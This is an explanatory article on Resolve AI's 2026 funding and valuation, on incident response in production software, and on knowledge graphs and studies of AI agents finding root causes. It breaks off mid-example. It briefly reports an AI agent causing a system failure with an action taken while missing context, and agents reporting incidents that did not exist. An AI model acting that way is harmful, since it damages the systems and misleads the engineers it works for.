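# Resolve AI's $125 million funding round and its AI for running production software

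## The February 2026 announcement and the work it concerns

Resolve AI is a San Francisco start-up that sells AI agents for running software after its release. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading the results. Resolve AI's agents investigate failures in a customer's live systems, propose causes and help engineers make repairs. On 4 February 2026 Resolve AI (2026) announced that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, a Series A, which is usually a start-up's first large sale of shares after its seed funding. The existing shareholders Greylock Partners, Unusual Ventures, Artisanal Ventures and A* each bought at least enough new shares to keep their percentage of the company. The six customers Resolve AI named are the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the delivery company DoorDash,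 the database maker MongoDB, the financial index provider MSCI, and the software companies Salesforce and Zscaler.

Some of the shares may have sold at a lower price, according to a TechCrunch story cited in December by SiliconANGLE's *Incident remediation startup Resolve AI reportedly valued at $1B* (2025). The February round brought the company's total funding to more than $150 million. In *ResolveAI raises $125M Series A to scale AI for prod*, co-founder and chief executive Spiros Xanthos said he planned to spend the money on research and model training, connections to more of the tools that engineers use, and support for large customers. The company then had more than 125 employees. In April 2026, it announced a further $40 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

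### Production, telemetry and alerts

Engineers use "production" to mean the live systems that run a company's software for its users, as opposed to the machines where programmers write and test it. An incident is a failure or slowdown in production that someone has to investigate and resolve.

A large application usually consists of many small programs, called services or microservices. Each does a narrow job, such as logging users in or taking payments, and they send one another requests over a network. In 2019 Splunk, which sells software for analysing machine data, cited the usual reasons for this design, flexibility and scale. A team can change the payment service without touching the rest, and can run more copies of it on a busy day. Kubernetes, a widely used piece of software, starts and restarts those copies across many machines. The drawback of the design is that no single person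 can easily see how all the services fit together.

Engineers therefore write the software to emit data about its own behaviour, called telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* distinguishes logs, metrics and traces. A log is a time-stamped message about one event. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as the share of requests that fail. A trace records what happened at each step of one request and how long each step took. For example, a request to load a web page may pass through a gateway, a service behind it and a database. "Observability" is the practice of using this data to work out what is happening inside a system.

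Nobody can watch all of this, so engineers set limits on some of the measurements, and monitoring software sends an alert when a measurement crosses its limit. The Google book chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* sorts alerts into tickets, emails and pages. A page interrupts the engineer on call, even at night. On many teams that engineer works in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping production software available and fast.

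A single incident can set off many alerts, and plenty of others go off when nothing needs attention. The Google chapter describes a period when the team behind Bigtable, a storage system, received so many alerts that sorting them took "unacceptable amounts of engineering time". The team often missed the problems that did affect users.

### From alert to recovery

Google expects an engineer who receives a page to investigate the alert, decide whether there is a real problem, limit the damage and find the root cause. The root cause is the defect whose repair gives confidence that the same problem will not happen again. If possible, the engineer limits the damage before fully explaining the problem. Remediation, the action that ends the incident, may be as simple as undoing the last change or restarting a service.

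One example is an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. According to the timeline in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), customers first saw errors at 11:28 UTC. An automated test detected them at 11:31, an engineer began investigating a minute later, and the company had opened an incident call by 11:35. The first visible trouble was in a storage service named Workers KV, so the team spent the next hour and a half trying to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Some engineers suspected an attack because the errors kept stopping and starting again, which was odd for an internal fault. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs outside its network, also happened to fail at the same time.

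The cause was a change Cloudflare had made to a database's permissions at 11:05, which made a routine query return duplicate rows. The query's output went into a file that Cloudflare uses to tell human visitors from bots. The extra rows pushed the file past the traffic-routing software's 200-entry limit, and the software crashed. The query ran every five minutes, and at first only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so some runs produced good files and others produced bad ones. As a result, the system repeatedly recovered and failed again.

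At 13:05 the team reduced the damage by routing two of the affected services around the failing software. By 13:37 it was confident that the file was the trigger, and by 14:30 it had restored a good older version everywhere. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06, and meanwhile a backlog of customers trying to log in overloaded Cloudflare's control panel. Most traffic recovered after three hours, a little over two of which had passed before the engineers settled on the cause.

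They had started in the wrong place because services depend on one another. If a database slows down, every service that queries it slows down too, and so does every service that waits for those. Alerts then go off wherever someone has set a limit, which may be several steps from the fault. In the words of the Google chapter, "one person's symptom is another person's cause." The database engineer has to find out why reads are slow, while the engineer in charge of the website needs only to learn that slow reads are causing the website's problem.

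AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) documents a much longer chain. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, uses three independent copies of one program to keep the network addresses of its DynamoDB database up to date, so that one copy can fail without harm. On the night of 19 October 2025, a slow copy overwrote a new address plan with an outdated one, another copy deleted the outdated plan during its clean-up, and the database no longer had an address in the region. Other AWS programs could not reach the database, including one that tracks the physical servers on which customers rent virtual machines, so customers could not start new machines. When they could again, network settings reached the new machines late, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service, and people who rang businesses that used AWS's call-centre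 product heard busy tones. Someone investigating those busy tones would have had to trace them back through several other failures to find the empty address record.

The AWS case also suggests that faster diagnosis helps more in some outages than in others. Engineers there identified the address problem within 50 minutes and had repaired it by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. The server-tracking program had been overwhelmed by its backlog, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Finding the original fault instantly could have saved Cloudflare about two hours out of its first three. It would have directly saved AWS less than an hour out of more than fourteen, though an earlier repair might have kept the backlog smaller.

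A failure can also appear days after the change that caused it. In Grafana Labs' *The rise of agentic AI in production* (2026), an edited podcast transcript, Xanthos described a bug in Resolve AI's own systems. Somebody had added a function that locked database records in no fixed order. The problem became visible a few days later, when a surge of events started many copies of the program at once and they got stuck waiting for one another's locks. Programmers had changed the same code several times in between, so the most recent change, which engineers would normally check first, was not the cause. Xanthos said the company's agent found the bug while a human colleague was still debugging.

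Resolve AI's backers say this kind of work takes up most of engineers' time, but none of them cites a study. Lightspeed's *Building the AI for Production* (2026) puts the share at roughly 70%, and Greylock's *Introducing Resolve* puts it at "up to 90%". Sebastian Duesterhoeft, a partner at Lightspeed, wrote that it was as much as 80% at many companies, according to PYMNTS's *Resolve AI Raises $125 Million for AI Agents That Maintain Software*. The monitoring company Catchpoint asks respondents to its reliability survey how much of their work is toil, roughly the repetitive manual part of operations. Its *SRE Report* (2026) gives a median of 30% for 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, after a gradual decline from 2020 to 2024. Toil is narrower than keeping software running, so both sets of figures can be true. But the investors' numbers are plausible only if they count nearly everything engineers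 do apart from building new features, and Greylock's figure does include time spent understanding existing code.

### The founders and the company before the round

Xanthos and his co-founder Mayank Agarwal, the chief technology officer, had worked on tools for this job long before Resolve AI. They met as graduate students at the University of Illinois and have worked together since 2012. Greylock's *How Resolve AI is Building Agents to Keep the World’s Software Running*, a profile by the investor that led the seed round, gives most of the earlier history. Xanthos grew up in Greece, turned down a job at Google and left a doctorate to help start Pattern Insight, which made software for analysing logs and which VMware bought in 2012. His next company was Ezhome, a home-maintenance business. He and Agarwal then founded Omnition to build tracing tools for applications made of many services. Splunk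 bought Omnition in 2019, before it had come out of stealth, and gained more than a dozen engineers. Xanthos then ran Splunk's observability business, which had more than 400 people by Lightspeed's count, and Agarwal became its chief architect.

Resolve AI also credits the pair with having "co-created OpenTelemetry", the open-source standard for producing telemetry that any vendor's tools can read. That is generous, and it would be safer to call Omnition's team early and heavy contributors. Sigelman and McLean, who came from the two parent projects, write in *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far* (2019) that OpenTelemetry began in May 2019 as a merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, and that its first committees consisted of people from Google, LightStep, Microsoft and Uber. But Google (2019) listed Omnition among five companies making major investments in OpenCensus, and a Splunk executive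 quoted in *Splunk Adds Omnition to DevOps Portfolio* called its small team especially active in maintaining both OpenCensus and OpenTelemetry. Splunk's *OpenTelemetry open collaboration* (2020) lists Omnition among the companies that led the merger, but Splunk owned Omnition by then.

According to Greylock, the idea for Resolve AI came from problems at Splunk, which had made six acquisitions in two and a half years and joined their systems together. Things broke in ways that nobody could predict. Engineers worked through the night on outages while Xanthos apologised to customers on the phone, and nearly the whole site reliability team left, one by one. At the company's launch, Xanthos had written in *Introducing Resolve AI* that 90% of the team resigned within six months because of burnout from on-call duty, and that Splunk at times froze changes to production for months to avoid outages.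 Greylock and Xanthos both have a financial interest in a good founding story, and neither gives the size of the team.

The two founders started Resolve AI in early 2024, at first with their own money. It came out of stealth on 1 October 2024 with $35 million in seed funding. Greylock led the round, joined by Unusual Ventures and individual investors including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind. Hu reported for Reuters, in *Greylock-backed Resolve AI raises $35 million in seed funding to help engineers*, that this was Greylock's largest investment of the year so far. At the time, Resolve AI had 16 employees and a few early customers, among them the database company DataStax. Sixteen months later, it had roughly eight times as many employees, and its customers included well-known technology companies.

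### From AI SRE to "AI for prod"

At launch, Resolve AI called its product an "AI Production Engineer". It investigated alerts and incidents and helped resolve them. The industry now calls this kind of product an AI SRE, and Xanthos applied that name to it retrospectively in the February 2026 post. The company uses its newer term, "AI for prod" (short for production), for a system of several agents that covers most of the work of operating software. That work includes diagnosing incidents, deciding whether to roll back a release, adjusting capacity, changing configurations and guiding code fixes. Resolve AI also wants the system to point out problems before anyone raises an alert, and to tell programmers how the existing software behaves in production while they write new code.

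Xanthos argues for the wider product on the grounds that even a simple alert requires a detailed understanding of one particular customer's systems, which agents can then use for other tasks with little extra work. The reasoning is sensible. Xanthos presents it as something the company learned along the way, but the October 2024 launch post had already listed incident prevention, cloud costs and code changes as natural extensions. In its report on the February round, PYMNTS said AI for prod serves as an AI site reliability engineer.

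The two posts differ more in how much they leave to humans. In 2024 the stated aim was to resolve 80% of alerts and incidents without human intervention. In February 2026 Xanthos described a product that makes recommendations "while keeping humans in control" and works beside engineers in chat programs such as Slack. The company still has the older ambition. SiliconANGLE's *Resolve AI raises $125M at $1B valuation to automate application maintenance* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Agarwal wrote that the company was pursuing "closed-loop automation", in which software carries out a repair as well as proposing it. Later that month Xanthos said on the Grafana Labs podcast that agents might resolve most incidents automatically by the end of 2026.

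## How the round was priced

A start-up's valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the number of shares in the company. Investors paid $125 million for part of Resolve AI, and its $1 billion valuation is what the whole company would cost at the same price per share. Suppose there were 100 million shares after the sale, and the new ones cost $10 each. The $125 million would have bought 12.5 million shares, or 12.5% of the company. The share count normally includes stock options that employees have not yet used and shares set aside for future hires, so the $1 billion may include shares that have not been issued yet.

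Resolve AI did not specify whether the $1 billion valuation includes the new cash (post-money) or excludes it (pre-money). This example assumes it is post-money. If it is pre-money, the company was worth $1.125 billion after the sale, and the investors got 125/1,125 of it, or 11.1%. The difference is about 1.4% of the company. That matters to the founders and employees, whose percentages shrink when the company issues new shares, but it matters little to anyone else. The distinction would matter much more if some investors paid a lower price than others.

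### One price or two

Investors sometimes buy a round in parts, called tranches. In some rounds, the company receives the second payment only if it meets a target. In others, the parts differ in price. The lead investor might buy most of its shares at a low price and the rest at a higher one, and the company then announces the higher valuation. The investor pays less on average than that valuation implies, and the start-up can present itself to customers and job applicants as a billion-dollar company.

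TechCrunch, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2025 that Resolve AI's round had a "multi-tranched structure". SiliconANGLE's summary did not give the lower share price or the number of shares sold at that price.

An invented example shows how much those details could matter. If investors put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion and $75 million at a valuation of $500 million, and the company again ends up with 100 million shares, the first group of shares costs $10 each and the second $5. The investors get 5 million shares at the higher price and 15 million at the lower one. They pay an average of $6.25 a share, which makes the effective valuation $625 million, although the headline valuation is still $1 billion. The founders, employees and seed investors give up 20% of the company, instead of the 12.5% they would have given up if all the money had come in at $1 billion.

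In February the company's announcement and Xanthos's post both called the round "non-blended", without defining the word. A blended valuation, like the $625 million above, is an average across tranches with different prices, so "non-blended" presumably means that everyone paid the same price. The word is unusual in a press release, and it was probably a response to the December story.

Both accounts could still be true. The terms may have changed in the nearly seven weeks between them, or the full $125 million may have been raised at a $1 billion valuation, with other shares sold separately at a lower price. Resolve AI put its total funding at "more than $150M", which doesn't suggest a large extra sale, since the $35 million seed round and the $125 million already add up to $160 million.

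On current evidence, a single price is more likely. Resolve AI knows the terms and made its statement on the record, while the December account reached SiliconANGLE third-hand. But the company has an interest in the higher figure, and it has not published the price per share.

Outsiders may be able to check the December story against Resolve AI's certificate of incorporation. A start-up files this document with the state where it is registered, which is Delaware for most American companies with venture capital, and anyone can order a copy. The certificate normally lists each class of preferred shares with its original price, so two classes of Series A shares from the same months at different prices would support the story. Companies also report private share sales to the federal securities regulator, but that form is less useful here because it gives the amount sold and the date of the first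 sale without the price per share.

### The April 2026 extension

On 16 April 2026 Resolve AI (2026) announced an extension of the Series A, selling another $40 million of shares at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The investment firm DST Global and Salesforce's investment arm, Salesforce Ventures, led the sale. An extension often repeats the terms of the original round, but these buyers paid far more than those who had bought ten weeks earlier, in February. SiliconANGLE's *Resolve AI raises $40M at $1.5B valuation to optimize production environments* (2026) reported that the valuation had risen by $500 million.

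If both valuations are post-money, $40 million of that increase is the new buyers' cash. The existing shares were worth the remaining $1.46 billion of the new valuation, 46% more than in February, if the company had issued no others since then. In the example with 100 million shares, the share price rose from $10 to $14.60. If the company had also created 5 million shares for new employees, the price would have risen to $13.90, a 39% gain.

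The February buyers' gain also depends on what they paid. The table below assumes that the $1.5 billion included the new $40 million and that the company issued no other shares.

| Reading of the February price | Part of the company bought | Valuation after the sale, at the average price paid | Average gain by April |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price, $1 billion with the new money | 12.5% | $1 billion | 46% |
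| One price, $1 billion before the new money | 11.1% | $1.125 billion | 30% |
| Invented example with two prices | 20% | $625 million | 134% |

These are gains on paper. The April investors bought less than 3% of the company, and the price they paid raised the value of everyone else's shares. One of the two lead investors belongs to Salesforce, which uses the product and so can judge from experience whether the agents work, as most investors cannot. But as a customer, Salesforce also has a reason to want Resolve AI well funded, apart from the return on its shares.

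In August the company still described the April sale as its latest financing, and no later round had become public by early December 2026.

### What the price of a preferred share measures

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which normally come with extra rights that the common shares held by founders and employees lack. The most important is the liquidation preference. If another company buys the start-up, the investors can either get their original money back before the common shareholders receive anything or take their percentage of the sale price.

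Suppose the February investors paid $125 million for 12.5% of Resolve AI on these terms, and leave aside the other investors' preferences. If the company later sold for $2 billion, they would take their 12.5%, or $250 million. If it sold for only $500 million, their 12.5% would be worth $62.5 million, so they would take back their $125 million instead. The other shareholders would divide the remaining $375 million, and an employee who owned 1% of the company would receive about $4.3 million instead of $5 million. If it sold for $200 million, the same employee would receive less than $900,000 instead of $2 million.

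The preferred share therefore includes a kind of insurance that the common share lacks, so it should cost more. A headline valuation counts every share at the price of the new preferred ones, which makes the company look somewhat more valuable than it is. The gap depends on the exact rights and on how likely the company is to be sold at a low price. Resolve AI has not announced the terms of its shares. Some investors accept a higher valuation in exchange for stronger protection than in this example, such as twice their money back.

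The price still carries some information. Investors who lead a round of this size normally see a company's accounts and contracts and talk to its customers before they buy. Lightspeed had no earlier stake whose value a high price would raise. Greylock and the other existing shareholders had watched the company since its early days, and according to Resolve AI they invested more than they needed to keep their percentages. They probably wouldn't have done so if they thought the business was going badly, but they also gained from a high price because it raised the stated value of the shares they already held. Investors who thought $1 billion was too much could only stay away, whereas in a stock market they could have sold shares and pushed the price down.

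### Revenue and expected growth

Investors often compare the prices of software companies by their revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by yearly revenue. For companies that sell subscriptions, they often use annual recurring revenue, the amount that current subscriptions would bring in over a year.

A revenue multiple can be calculated for Glean, which makes AI search tools for businesses. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Glean had reached $200 million in annual recurring revenue. Its last valuation, in June, was $7.2 billion, or 36 times that figure. But revenue had doubled in the nine months to December, so the multiple when investors bought in June was between 36 and 72.

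LangChain, whose tools help programmers build AI agents, is closer to Resolve AI in size. It raised the same $125 million in October 2025, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In July, TechCrunch had put its annual recurring revenue at $12 million to $16 million, which would make the valuation 78 to 104 times revenue. A LangChain spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the estimate was "low for where we are today", so the true multiple was lower, but the company did not provide a better number.

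Resolve AI's announcements of February, April and August 2026 do not include its revenue, so its revenue multiple cannot be calculated from them. At a $1 billion valuation, a multiple of 36 would mean revenue of about $28 million, and a multiple of 100 would mean $10 million. The actual figure could be outside that range.

The closest thing to a sales figure came on 17 August, when Resolve AI (2026) announced that new bookings, the value of newly signed contracts, had risen 128% from one quarter to the next. Revenue follows as the company provides the service. The company also said it had closed more new business in the second quarter than in the previous two quarters combined.

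Bookings in the second quarter were 128% higher than in the first, so the fact that they also exceeded the previous two quarters combined adds little. If bookings were 100 in the first quarter and 228 in the second, the last quarter of 2025 only had to be below 128. Bookings could have fallen by a fifth over the winter and both statements would still be true. Both would also be true whether bookings rose from $1 million to $2.28 million or from $10 million to $22.8 million. The second quarter was clearly much better than the first, but it was only about two weeks old when Resolve AI announced the April sale, so neither group of investors can have relied on the result.

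Investors accept high multiples because they are paying for revenue that does not exist yet. Suppose a buyer believes a company has a 20% chance of being worth $10 billion in six years and will otherwise be worth nothing. The average outcome is $2 billion, so a buyer who pays $1 billion can expect to double the money, a return of about 12% a year, even though four out of five such investments fail. If the chance of success is really 10%, the average outcome is $1 billion and the expected return is zero. Nobody can measure that chance, and well-informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of two.

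Lightspeed expects demand to grow because AI is increasing the amount of software in the world. Duesterhoeft wrote, in a post quoted by PYMNTS, that "more code creates more complexity, more incidents, and slower progress." This is plausible. It fits the rise in toil that Catchpoint's survey found for 2025, but one year's increase after several years of decline is weak evidence. AI could also reduce the number of incidents if it gets better at testing code before release. Even if demand does grow, customers may choose a competitor such as Traversal, which reached the same $1 billion valuation when it raised $120 million in November 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Traversal raises $120M at $1B valuation for its AI reliability agents*.

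### What the money is for

Resolve AI has described its spending plans only in general terms, without giving amounts. In a February post, Xanthos listed research, integrations, customer support, better reasoning about production, the controls that large companies require, and progress towards systems that carry out repairs themselves. In its announcement, the company also mentioned hiring more engineers and expanding the team that markets and sells the product. The plans for the April funding were similar but added a research group called Resolve AI Labs.

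If each employee costs roughly $400,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the 125 people the company employed in February would cost about $50 million a year. The $125 million would cover that for two and a half years, even with no income from customers. Computing bills would shorten that period, and training models can be expensive, but the round was still large enough to pay for a much bigger company.

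Some of the growth was to come from a stronger sales effort. The August announcement was mainly about the appointment of Jason Forget as president and the company's first chief revenue officer. Forget runs the commercial organisation worldwide. He came from the database company Cockroach Labs, where he was also president and chief revenue officer and ran sales, marketing, partnerships and customer support. Resolve AI credits him with helping several software companies grow from less than $1 million in annual recurring revenue to more than $350 million, but does not name them.

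Xanthos said the company's next phase was about turning its momentum into "broad enterprise adoption". Its public customer lists do not yet show much of that. Resolve AI named six customers in February and five in both April and August. MongoDB was gone from the list by April and Salesforce by August, when Autodesk, which makes design software, was added. These lists are advertisements that leave out most customers, so a missing name does not mean a lost contract.

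## How the software learns a customer's systems

Resolve AI's agents start with no information about a new customer's systems. Their language models can describe how databases and Kubernetes behave in general, but not which database the customer's payment service uses or which alerts go off every night when nothing is wrong. Before the agents can investigate much, the software has to connect to the customer's tools and work out how the parts of the customer's systems fit together.

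### Connections to the customer's tools

Resolve AI's *AI agents that work with your prod* lists the tools the agents fetch data from: the monitoring products Datadog, Grafana, Splunk and Prometheus, the code host GitHub, Kubernetes, the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, the document tool Notion, and Slack. SiliconANGLE adds cybersecurity tools and the task and ticket tracker Jira. The monitoring products supply logs, metrics and traces. GitHub holds the code and its past changes, and deployment records show when a change reached production. Tickets and chat messages contain what people noticed and decided. According to Resolve AI, the data stays in these tools and the agents fetch only what a task requires.

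The company supplies a small program called the Satellite, which runs inside a customer's private network. It passes the agents' queries to systems there and returns the results over an encrypted connection. It also gets a list of services, pods and machines from Kubernetes (a pod usually holds one running copy of a service). Resolve AI's *Resolve Satellite* gives the default interval between these readings as ten minutes in two places and five minutes in another. The Satellite has read-only access to Kubernetes, and customers can narrow what it reads.

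Each tool labels its data with an environment name, such as "production" or "staging", and the names have to match across tools. If the monitoring product uses "production" and the Satellite uses "prod", the software cannot link alerts, logs and dashboards during an investigation, according to Resolve AI's *Integrations*.

### The knowledge graph

From this data the software builds a knowledge graph, a searchable map of components and the links between them. *Empowering Agentic AI with Knowledge Graphs*, by the company's chief architect, Karis, states that a large company's graph can have more than 50,000 components and 500,000 links. Each link joins two components, so at those numbers the average component has 20 links. Resolve AI designed its own query language, Gragg, so agents can request the part of the graph they need.

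A very small graph might describe an online shop. The shop application uses a checkout service, which runs as three pods. Two pods are on machine A and one is on machine B, and both machines keep their data on storage array S. A product search service runs on machine C, which uses a different array.

Suppose checkout becomes slow. The links down from checkout lead to three pods, two machines and one array, so machine C and its array can be checked later. If only the pods on machine A are slow, the machine is the likely cause. If all three pods are slow, the fault is more likely to be in something they share, such as the checkout code or array S. If an unrelated service that also uses array S has slowed down too, the array is a more likely cause than the code. Manoj Acharya, a vice-president of engineering at Grafana Labs, used the same logic on the Grafana Labs podcast, saying that when many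 services call one database and the database is in trouble, it is probably the root cause.

Kubernetes records which machine each pod runs on. Traces can show how services are linked, but many companies trace only part of their software. For the rest, Resolve AI can use DNS, the system that turns a name such as "checkout" into a network address, because one service normally has to look up another's address before contacting it. Resolve AI's *DNS Tap* explains that the customer's DNS server sends a log of these lookups to the Satellite, and that the software records a dependency whenever one service looks up another. Customers do not have to change their own code.

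### An application error traced to hardware

*When Resolve AI traced an app error through k8s* ("k8s" is short for Kubernetes), by company employees Methe and Krovvidi, describes such a search. An engineer asks why an application's front end is slow. The software follows the links from the application to its service, to the pods, to a server in a rack and finally to the storage cluster. It lists 12 affected pods in six namespaces, the groups into which Kubernetes divides its workloads, and finds that a storage array is running outdated firmware known to cause delays under heavy load.

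The search takes three minutes. Methe and Krovvidi estimate that people would need hours, because four teams would each have to check their own layer. The platform team, for instance, would see that the pods were healthy after a restart and suspect the application. The graph helps because it spans those layers. Shared storage could explain slow pods in six namespaces more easily than a mistake in one team's code could.

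The investigation described in the post is a reconstruction based on what the company had seen at several customers, and the post gives two different causes for the problem. In the comparison with manual work, the cause is the storage firmware and the remedy is a patch. Elsewhere, it is failing memory modules in one server, and the remedy is to move the workloads and replace the modules. Either fault could slow an application, but replacing the memory would leave the old firmware in place. The post opens with a real case from the previous week, in which the software traced a timeout to hardware "within minutes", but it provides no record of that investigation. The reconstruction therefore explains how the search is supposed to work, but is weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

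### What engineers know but never wrote down

Some of what an investigator needs to know isn't recorded in any tool. Experienced engineers know which alerts to ignore, what the abbreviations in the logs stand for and which service usually breaks first. In *Introducing AI for prod*, Agarwal gives the example of an engineer who tells the agent to check the Redis cluster first, because the pattern usually points to a problem with cached data. (Redis is a database that many companies use to keep temporary copies of data for quick access.) The software stores the engineer's correction for later investigations.

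Resolve AI collects this knowledge from past incidents, Slack threads, internal documents and runbooks, which are written instructions for handling a particular alert. Before the first alert, in a step the company calls seeding, the software also explores the connected tools and drafts a description of the customer's systems for the engineers to correct. After that it learns from ratings, written comments and remarks in chat. In Resolve AI's *How the agent learns and improves over time*, the engineer Noah Schlager says that seeding has cut the set-up time from weeks to hours. He also points out that language models easily produce plausible but wrong descriptions, and says the company tests whether changes to the stored knowledge improve investigations.

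Customers still have to write a fair amount themselves. Resolve AI said in an early post that the graph needed no "upfront training or user input", but its *Knowledge setup guide* asks each team for a file of about 10,000 characters with an overview of its systems, a glossary and advice on searching its data. The guide also recommends runbooks for the most frequent alerts and instructions for reading the main dashboards. The software drafts some of this material. One sample document warns that the problem behind a front-end alert probably started in another service. The post and the guide are compatible if the software can map the components by itself but needs people to explain how to interpret what it finds.

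There is some evidence that a record of past incidents helps. *The Long Game*, an article on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, describes a University of Washington team's agent that writes a short report after each failure it resolves. When the agent was given reports from an earlier run of the same benchmark, its mean time to resolve fell by 38%. That is close to the best case, since the earlier run had already dealt with the same faults. The result suggests that memory is valuable for failures that recur, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

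### Where the map can fail

It is hard to find a fault by following links if the faulty component is missing from the graph. The component may be missing because it emits no telemetry or because the customer has not connected the tool that monitors it. Missing knowledge about a component can be just as harmful. In *Six reasons DIY agents fail at incident root cause analysis*, Sahota and Krovvidi, who work in marketing at Resolve AI, describe an agent that caused a system failure with an action that looked reasonable. The agent lacked a detail about an important batch job that another team had mentioned on Slack months earlier. Their example is a home-built agent, the kind Resolve AI wants to replace, but the problem is not specific to home-built agents.

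The map can also be out of date. Kubernetes can move a pod to another machine within seconds, so a ten-minute-old map may point to the wrong machine. Written knowledge stays accurate longer, but its errors can be harder to notice. Sahota and Krovvidi say that a runbook from March is wrong by April, and that an outdated knowledge base is "worse than none, because the agent trusts it." The Washington team gives the example of a report that a service crashes without a certain setting. If programmers later remove the need for the setting, an agent relying on the report will waste time on a cause that no longer exists.

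Software can remove some stale entries automatically. Resolve AI deletes its copy of an imported runbook when the customer deletes the original, and Grafana Labs' *How knowledge graph processes data* describes a similar product in which links expire. Neither method catches an outdated runbook that the customer hasn't deleted. Xanthos said on the podcast that the graph "doesn't have to be perfect", because the agents can also explore the live systems as they work. That defence is reasonable as long as the agents do check the runbooks against those systems.

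A link between two services may be current and correct but still mislead. A DNS lookup shows that one service prepared to contact another, but not that the first would fail without the second. For example, a checkout service might send usage counts to an analytics service and keep working when the analytics service is down. An agent that treated every link as a possible route for a fault would investigate many services that had not caused the problem.

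Faults can also spread between services that never contact each other. For example, two services on the same machine may compete for memory. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods based on dependency graphs often miss such failures. Adding links from pods to machines and storage to the graph helps. But in the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, the fault spread through a file that one system produced and others loaded, and a map of calls and machines could easily have left out that dependency.

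### Tests of whether a map helps

Several studies have measured how much structured information helps an agent, though none used Resolve AI's graph. *PRAXIS* (2025) tested an agent that follows links between services and between pieces of code inside a service. It identified the root cause in 73.9% of its attempts on 30 scenarios, 3.4 times the rate of ordinary agents that chose their own next step. *GALA* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the links between services to limit where an agent looked. On two benchmarks, its system ranked the true cause first over 25 percentage points more often than the best competing method based on a language model. Both systems differed from their competitors in other ways, so their graphs may not account for all of the improvement.

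A cleaner test is to give the same agent the same task with and without the extra information. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, did this in May with a product sold by their employer, also named Causely. The product keeps a map of components and a library of common failures and their symptoms. It scores each possible cause by multiplying how common the cause is by the probability that it would produce each symptom present, then picks the cause with the highest score.

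Suppose payment faults and shipping faults are equally common, and both checkout and shipping are showing errors. If a payment fault produces checkout errors 90% of the time and shipping errors 80% of the time, its score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If a shipping fault produces checkout errors 10% of the time and shipping errors 95% of the time, its score is 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. The payment fault is therefore about 7.6 times as likely. This calculation assumes that the symptoms of a given fault occur independently, and it can only compare causes that are in the library.

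The researchers took a demonstration shop made of 24 services and added a bug that made the payment service reject every transaction. They tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and two versions of HolmesGPT, an operations agent, running on different language models. Each of these four configurations answered six questions about the broken shop and three about a healthy one, both with and without Causely, for a total of 72 runs.

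| Result | Without Causely | With Causely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, broken shop | 21 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct answers, healthy shop | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Average time, broken shop | 73 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Average tokens, broken shop | 308,000 | 123,000 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token. Dalal and colleagues report a 60% fall in tokens and a 63% fall in time, which is the average of the four configurations' separate reductions. They also say that accuracy in diagnosing the root cause rose from 75% to 100% on the broken shop, but those percentages come from both shops combined, where the score on root-cause questions rose from 9 of 12 to 12 of 12. On the broken shop alone, three configurations each went from five correct answers out of six to all six, and Claude Code already had all six correct.

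There were too few runs to show much about accuracy. If Causely made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap as large as 21 against 24 would still appear by chance nearly a quarter of the time. Across all 36 pairs of runs, the score rose from 29 to 35, and a gap that large would appear by chance about 5% of the time. The five researchers, all Causely employees, acknowledge that their samples were small and that they tested only one type of fault.

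Accuracy improved more on the healthy shop, where agents without Causely sometimes reported an incident that didn't exist. Codex attributed one to a restart 74 minutes earlier. Two of the three questions mentioned a checkout alert even though nothing was wrong, which made the mistake easier to make. The weakness still matters because real engineers also ask about false alarms.

The result is also limited as evidence about maps because agents with Causely could query it directly for the root cause, so much of the experiment tested whether Causely's diagnosis of one bug was right. The savings in time and tokens are more convincing because they appeared in every configuration, but they are small in absolute terms. The average investigation was 48 seconds shorter and, with the inexpensive models tested, 3 to 14 cents cheaper, not counting the price of Causely.

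Grafana Labs, another vendor, found a much bigger effect on accuracy when it replayed one of its own failures for *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026). A customer had begun to put large blocks of data into a field that the log system indexes, so the index outgrew the servers' memory and searches slowed down. The same fault produced a surge of heavy queries, which looked like a separate cause. Without the graph, the agent blamed the queries in ten of 16 runs and found the true cause in only one. With the graph, it found the true cause in 15 of 16 runs and made about half as many queries of its own. The cost was the same, however, so Causely's savings may not carry over to larger systems or other products.

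Grafana Labs sells its graph and chose this incident because it should suit the graph. It also replayed an incident in which the graph was not expected to help, because the decisive evidence was a log line naming a slow service, and the graph did not contain that line. The agent found the cause in 8 of 16 runs with the graph and 7 of 16 without it. A company considering any of these products could learn a lot by counting how many of its own past incidents had root causes that the product's map would have included.

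## How agents search for the cause of a failure

Once the software has mapped a customer's systems, its agents can investigate failures there. They begin as soon as an alert goes off, before the on-call engineer has started, according to Resolve AI's *Investigates iteratively and gets you to root cause*.

An online shop's checkout service runs as three pods and saves orders in a database. Opening a database connection takes time, so each pod keeps a set of up to 20 open connections, called a connection pool, for checkouts to use. A checkout uses one connection for about a tenth of a second, so with 60 connections in all, the service could handle about 600 checkouts a second, compared with the 100 it normally gets.

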